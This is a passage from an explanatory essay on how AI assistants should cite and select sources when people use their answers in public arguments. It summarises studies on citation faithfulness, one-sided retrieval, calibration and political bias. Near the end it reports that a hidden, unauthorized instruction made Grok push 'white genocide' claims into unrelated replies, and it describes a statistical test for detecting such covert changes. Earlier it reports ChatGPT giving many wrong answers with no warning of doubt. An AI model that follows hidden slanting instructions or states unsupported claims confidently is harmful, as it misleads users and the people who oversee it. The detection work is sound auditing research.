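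None of these experiments both used an assistant that brings in outside evidence and measured argument quality independently. Li and colleagues measured argument quality but kept the AI from supplying facts. Vuk and colleagues counted arguments but did not assess their quality.

Private conversations with an AI can't replace public threads, because they seem to affect people differently from group discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared AI conversations involving 4,088 Americans with earlier deliberative polls, in which people discuss policies in organised groups. The conversations shifted opinions in ways that correlated with the polls' shifts. The polls had also brought the views of Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the researchers found no evidence that the AI conversations did.

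A Finnish experiment may come closer. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe a trial with about 400 students in spring 2026. It varied whether participants used AI to learn about the subject and whether AI helped combine their views. The University of Turku says the researchers will analyse learning, critical thinking and the quality of the discussions. The students met in organised small groups to discuss the use of AI in universities, so even this trial won't show what happens when someone uses an assistant to win an argument in front of an audience.

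## What would honest handling of sources require of a model?

The failures described so far suggest eight requirements for an answer that people will use in an argument, from citing pages that exist to admitting when a search found nothing. Outsiders can test all eight, at least roughly, and models already meet some of them.

### Real pages that support the sentence

The easiest requirement is that every cited page exists and that the assistant opened it. Anyone can check whether a page exists by clicking the link, and a short program such as urlhealth can remove most dead links, so assistants have little excuse for citing them. It's harder to check whether the assistant opened the page, because a link looks the same whether the model read a whole report or two lines of it in the search results. A website's owner could check the server logs to see whether the assistant fetched a page before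 citing it, but the logs wouldn't show whether it had read a stored copy. AI companies could settle the question by marking each link as "opened" or "seen in search results".

The cited page must also support the sentence beside it, which anyone can check by reading the two together. In August 2025, GPT-5's deep research mode was far better at citing pages that did so than its faster, ordinary search, which therefore had plenty of room to improve. An assistant could run this check itself before replying. It would then remove the link to the council's website from "The limit saved lives" and present the claim as its own inference.

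### Pages that shaped the answer

A citation can pass both of those tests even if the model wrote the answer from memory and found the page afterwards. Abbas and colleagues test citation faithfulness by changing the pages and seeing whether the answer changes. Outsiders can do this with a model that accepts documents directly, but they can't edit the council's website to test a finished product. They can look for facts that have recently changed instead. If the council corrects 7 deaths to 8, and the assistant cites the corrected page but still gives 7, it was probably relying on memory or an old copy.

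Current models can rely on the pages they receive. In *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), five models from different companies gave answers that leaned the same way as the documents they were given. The researchers had told the models to base every substantive claim on the documents, so the result doesn't show how faithful ordinary assistants are without that instruction. But it does show that the more closely a model follows its sources, the more of their slant it passes on, which makes a fair selection of sources even more important for a faithful assistant.

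### A fair selection of the evidence

An unfair selection is hard to detect, because every sentence can be true and every citation accurate. Yang and colleagues deliberately created this problem for 210 contested questions on 42 topics by adding 588 factual but one-sided documents to a search collection. Two people checked 252 of these documents, and after review the researchers judged all 252 to be verifiable and one-sided.

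Claude Opus 4.8 then answered each question from the top five search results. Another model labelled each answer as for, against or neutral, which gave a stance score for the whole set:

s = (answers for − answers against) ÷ (answers for + answers against + neutral answers)

The researchers tried two corrections. One was a quota, for which a small classifier sorted the top 20 results by side and passed on two documents for, two against and one neutral. If it ran short of one kind, it looked further down the results. The other was an instruction which told the model that its material might be lopsided and that it should weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. These are the scores when the added documents made up about 19% of the for-and-against material on each topic:

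| Correction | Added documents argued for | Added documents argued against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Quota only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota and instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction achieved much less than the quota because it couldn't add documents that the search had left out. With both corrections, the four other models also scored within about 0.06 of zero. The method adds no extra calls to the large model, so cost is a poor reason not to use something like it.

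A score of zero only means that answers for and against were equally common across the 210 questions. Individual answers could still be one-sided, and the classifier sometimes mistook one side for the other. A real search may also find nothing for one side in the top 50 results, in which case the highest-ranked results fill the quota.

A model that receives all sides can still choose unfairly among their facts. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, tested this with 1,907 questions about American political news, each paired with an article from a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning outlet. They broke down answers based on each article into about 71,400 facts and labelled about 5,200 of them as slanted. A slanted fact may be true, but only one of the three articles' answers contained it, and including it could sway readers. Each model then answered from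 all three articles at once, and the researchers calculated:

- coverage = neutral facts in the answer ÷ neutral facts available
- bias ratio = slanted facts in the answer ÷ all facts in the answer

Coverage and bias ratio tended to rise together. GPT-4o-mini had the highest coverage of the first five models tested, at 58.7%, and also the highest bias ratio. Attempts to remove the slant mostly made answers less informative. One training method cut Qwen2-7B's bias ratio from 10.0% to 2.4%, but also cut its coverage from 54.0% to 20.6%. An auditor who counted only slanted facts would therefore give an assistant a better score for leaving facts out.

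The published figures also suggest that models don't filter out slanted facts at all. On 500 of the questions, eight open models repeated between 35% and 54% of the neutral facts and between 41% and 66% of the slanted ones. Every model repeated a larger share of the slanted facts from each side than of the neutral ones. This comparison is rough because questions without slanted facts count only towards the neutral average. People also agreed only moderately about which facts were slanted. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and have at most 72 billion parameters, so the leading assistants of late 2026 may do better.

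An outsider could test a finished assistant by listing the main findings of a recent expert review, asking the assistant the same question several times, and counting the findings that appear in its answers. This works for nuclear energy but not for a speed limit that no expert has studied.

### Copies counted once

Joan and Pete's assistant cited the council and a newspaper that had repeated the council's figures. Suppose a trustworthy report multiplies the odds of a claim by 4. Two independent reports should take a reader from even odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, but a report and its copy should take them only to 4 to 1, or 80%. An outsider can check whether an answer counts copies as independent sources by tracing each cited page to the origin of its information, then comparing the number of origins with the number of sources the answer seems to offer.

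Search systems already have a method that could help. Maximal marginal relevance, which Yang and colleagues used as a comparison for their quota, picks pages one at a time by this score:

λ × (relevance to the question) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the most similar page already chosen)

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the assistant has already picked the council's page. The newspaper article has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity to the council's page of 0.95, so it scores −0.025. The bus company's page has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.3, so it scores 0.15 and the assistant picks it next.

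This would catch near-copies but could miss an article that reworded the press release. It also doesn't ensure balance, since five very differently worded pages can all argue for the same side. Some other methods could make the copying problem worse. GRADA, a defence against planted pages described by Yang and colleagues, promotes documents that closely resemble many others and demotes isolated ones. It might rank a press release reprinted by twenty sites above the only article whose reporter had checked the figures.

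### Confidence, and searches that find nothing

An assistant should be only as confident as its evidence warrants. If an outsider checks 100 claims that an assistant calls about 80% likely, finding that anywhere from 72 to 88 are true is compatible with good calibration. Most answers don't contain percentages, so several readers would first have to estimate how sure each claim sounds.

At a minimum, honest handling of sources requires a model to admit when a search found nothing. Assistants were bad at this in early 2025. The German broadcaster DW's *How trustworthy are AI fact checks?* (2025) reports ChatGPT's results in the Columbia Journalism Review test, which asked AI search tools to identify 200 news excerpts. ChatGPT got 134 wrong, signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers, and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of its wrong answers came with no warning.

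Assistants can do better. Grok, for example, consistently replied that it couldn't verify the rumour about the Iranian general Esmail Qaani. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August the company clarified its rules on how its models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

A good test would mix questions that have findable answers with questions about studies that don't exist, because otherwise an assistant could pass by declining everything. The wording of an honest answer matters too. "Three searches found no study of this limit" is accurate, but readers could easily take "there is no evidence that the limit works" as evidence that it failed.

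### The same facts for both sides

If Joan and Pete ask about the same limit, they should get the same facts. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets out a similar principle, that a model may mirror the user's tone but should keep its reasoning, coverage and factual grounding the same whatever the slant of the prompt.

OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five versions each, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One question asked what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version began by saying that the country was being invaded, and the charged liberal one called border policy racist. GPT-5 stayed close to objective when the wording was neutral or slightly slanted, but showed moderate bias when the wording was charged. Strongly liberal wording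 had more effect than strongly conservative wording.

OpenAI tested its own model, GPT-5, and also used it as the grader. It left web search out of the test, although many of the problems in public arguments start with the choice of sources. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in actual use show signs of political bias, but that figure covers all responses, most of which aren't about politics. If 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased.

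In the August 2026 test by Botas and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 hardly leaned towards the user's opinion in conversation. This is better evidence that a model can pass, at least in that setting.

An outsider could run a stricter test by asking each side's version of a question with search turned on and listing the facts and sources in each answer. Because answers to the same wording also vary, the outsider should ask one version twice. The assistant fails if its answers to the two versions differ much more than its two answers to the same version.

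### Joan and Pete's question again

Suppose a thorough search about the 20 mph limit finds the council's yearly counts, the newspaper article that repeats them, and the bus company's figures, but no study of the limit. This is a short version of the answer that Joan and Pete received:

> Road deaths fell from 12 to 7, so the limit saved lives (links: council, newspaper). "Halved" is an exaggeration.

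A better answer would be only a little longer:

> Road deaths fell from 12 in the year before the limit to 7 in the year after (link: council). That is a 42% drop, not a halving. It is weak evidence that the limit worked, because chance alone would produce a second year this low almost one time in five (own calculation). Bus journeys now take two minutes longer (link: bus company). A local newspaper repeats the council's figures. Three searches found no study comparing these roads with similar ones that kept the old limit, so it is still unclear whether the limit saved lives.

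| Requirement | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| The pages exist and the assistant opened them | Exist; opening uncertain | Exist; opening uncertain |
| They support the sentence | No, the council never credits the limit | Yes |
| The assistant relied on them | Can't tell from the text | Can't tell from the text |
| The selection is fair | No, it ignores the buses | Yes, given what the search found |
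| Copies count once | No, it offers two links for one count | Yes |
| Confidence fits the evidence | No | Yes |
| Both sides get the same facts | Can't tell from one answer | Can't tell from one answer |
| It admits what the search didn't find | No | Yes |

Joan and Pete can judge most of these requirements by reading the answer and opening its links. The others need repeated tests or records from the company, so even a careful reader has to take some of the assistant's honesty on trust. The second answer doesn't prove either of them right, which might disappoint whoever asked, but they can still usefully discuss what happened on similar roads without the limit.

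### When someone asks for one side

Pete may have a good reason to ask only for evidence against the limit. Perhaps he is preparing for a council meeting where Joan's side will present its own case. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 version of the company's public rules for its models, allows for this. It gives the example of a user who wants an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys. The model should write it, and refusing is a violation. OpenAI's tests for political bias also don't penalise one-sided coverage that the user requested.

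The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps objectivity as the default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they want to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). So the model should argue one side when asked to "give me the case against the limit", but it should answer "did the limit do nothing?" fairly even if Pete is obviously hoping for a yes.

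That rule protects Pete, who knows what he asked for, but not people who see the answer without the question. An assistant could help them by starting one-sided answers with a line such as "The case against the 20 mph limit, as requested". Pete could delete the line, but he would then be responsible for hiding it. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a fuller disclosure of this kind halved a chatbot's persuasive effect. Some of the lost effect might have been justified, but readers should give less weight to facts that someone chose to support one side than to a fair sample.

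When Pete asks in public, the assistant should be stricter, because its reply goes to everyone in the thread. It could answer the open question in a sentence or two and then give the case he requested. People scrolling through the thread may not know whose case they are reading. That makes the reply different from a lawyer's brief, which doesn't have to include the other side's arguments but is read in court by people who know whose it is.

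A request for one side also doesn't justify making false claims or leaving out something the user badly needs to know. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage from the new Spec that seems to fit this case. Under that passage, the model should consider what a user might want after learning more, noticing a missed consequence or taking longer to decide, but it shouldn't treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as one the user has made. For Pete, that could mean writing the case he asked for and adding the strongest objection he is likely to face. Writing a balanced essay instead would go too far.

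### Balance when the evidence isn't balanced

Giving both sides equal space can mislead people more than presenting only one side. Suppose ten equally strong studies test a factual claim, and each one doubles or halves the odds that it is true. The table shows how confident a reader who starts at 50% would be after reading different selections of these studies.

| Evidence | All ten studies | Only the studies in favour | Two from each side, or as many as exist |
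|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for, 5 against | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 9 for, 1 against | 99.6% | 99.8% | 67% |

A quota like the one Yang and colleagues tested suits questions such as their 210, which have no widely accepted answer, because presenting only one side is a serious mistake when the evidence is evenly split. If nine studies agree and one disagrees, however, leaving out the one barely matters, while the quota makes a nearly settled question look open. The quota would therefore be a bad way to answer whether vaccines cause autism.

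OpenAI's 2025 Spec is meant to avoid both mistakes. It instructs the model to give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", and to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. But acceptance and evidence can conflict, as when half of a country believes something that nearly all studies contradict.

It helps to separate the factual parts of an argument from the rest. Joan and Pete disagree about whether deaths fell, whether the limit was the cause, and whether safer roads would be worth slower buses. On the first two questions, which are factual, evidence should decide how much space each view gets. The last depends on what people value, so an assistant should present the main positions fairly even if one is less popular. The 2025 Spec similarly calls for the best-supported answer on factual questions and, on most moral ones, relevant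 context without a stance.

The model still has to judge how the evidence divides, and it could get that wrong. A published expert review offers some protection, because readers can compare the answer with it. If there is no review, the assistant should make clear that the estimate is its own.

### Who decides which outlets are reliable?

Someone has to decide how much weight an outlet such as the Kalamazoo Beacon deserves. An assistant that gives all websites equal weight is easy to exploit, but whoever lists the good outlets gains influence over every argument in which people use the assistant.

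If the company decides, its owners' politics may affect the answers. Outside rating firms spread that power more widely, but they typically rate whole outlets. Lai and colleagues, who took their political labels from AllSides, warn that outlet labels can be wrong for individual articles. They also stress that "center" describes an outlet's relative position and doesn't mean neutral. Letting users choose would respect their preferences, but most liberals and most conservatives in the experiment by He and colleagues chose the chatbot that leaned their way. Joan and Pete could then each have an assistant that relied only on their own side's newspapers.

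It is better to start by asking who could know the fact. The council is the best source for its own count of road deaths, though it has an interest in its policy looking successful. The bus company knows how long its journeys take but not whether the limit made the roads safer. This approach doesn't depend much on anyone's politics, and an assistant can explain it in a few words. It works less well for national news, where few readers can check the original evidence, so an assistant also has to give some weight to an outlet's record of errors and corrections.

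Outsiders can test a model for political favouritism by giving it the same article under different outlets' names. Its assessment might reasonably change if one outlet has a much worse record for accuracy. If two outlets have similar records and the model rates the article as credible under only one name, the model's developer should have to explain why.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI gives the most detailed public account of these rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, argues that as models do more consequential work, they need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. The new version lists five values, with faithfulness to human intent first. Another is honesty and transparency, which covers being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.

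Honesty can conflict with following a user's intent when the user wants to win an argument. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He otherwise finds the document much like its predecessor in philosophy and practice, which suggests that most of the 2025 rules on objectivity still describe what OpenAI wants.

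OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The company has also published tests that measure the gap (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Tests like these make a written rule more useful, because people can see whether a model follows it.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and emphasizes character and virtue. An outsider can easily test a rule against guessing which side a user wants. A character trait such as honesty might cover situations that nobody thought to write a rule for, but people could reasonably disagree about whether an answer shows it.

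xAI's instructions to Grok give another view of what a developer wants. In July 2025 it told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. OpenAI's 2025 rules ask the model to favour reliable sources and well-supported positions, whereas that instruction told Grok to distrust a whole class of source before reading it. xAI could reply that newspapers really do have slants and that the instruction covered only opinions, not facts. But the line between them is often unclear, and a model could use the instruction to dismiss a newspaper's analysis while accepting an anonymous post that made the opposite case. The instruction did at least become public, so people could argue about it.

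### Instructions that readers can't see

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things, such as the television company HBO. The Trump administration had just brought white South Africans to the US as refugees, and Trump had said they faced a genocide, a claim DW describes as lacking any proof. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said it had investigated thoroughly.

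People noticed because the replies were so out of place. If the change had affected only questions about South Africa, the replies would have looked like ordinary answers, and users might have taken them for the results of a search. Anyone who relies on an assistant in an argument therefore needs to know about instructions that affect its position or its choice of sources. If Pete doesn't know about an instruction, he can't question it the way he can question the motives of a newspaper he can identify.

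OpenAI makes a similar case for publishing its own rules in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which calls for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". But OpenAI's 2025 Spec treats outside developers' instructions as private by default. In one of its examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model gives that opinion to a user who may not know about the instruction. OpenAI limits the danger by ruling out such slants where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT.

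Companies have some good reasons to keep their models' instructions secret. Detailed safety instructions can contain the information they are meant to protect, and a developer may not want competitors to copy its work. Neither reason applies to an instruction to favour one side of a public controversy or distrust certain newspapers. Companies could publish such instructions and keep the rest private.

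Publishing the instructions wouldn't have been enough to prevent the May episode, because an unauthorised change can make the running instructions differ from the published ones. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, offer a test that outsiders can run without seeing any instructions. They ask a model the same questions at two different times, several times each, and use software to turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average the lists for each time and measure how similar the two averages are. Then they repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages at least as far apart as the real ones, something has probably changed.

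The researchers tried the test on models given biased instructions, such as to let belief in a particular conspiracy theory influence their answers without mentioning it. Across all their experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed. With instructions based on Grok 4's real ones, it detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons.

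An ordinary model update could also trigger the test, and a slant that was there from the start would not. A weekly test at the 5% threshold would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it would need a stricter threshold or a second check. The test also can't show what the new instruction is or whether it made the answers worse. To find out, people would have to compare the answers themselves or see the instructions.
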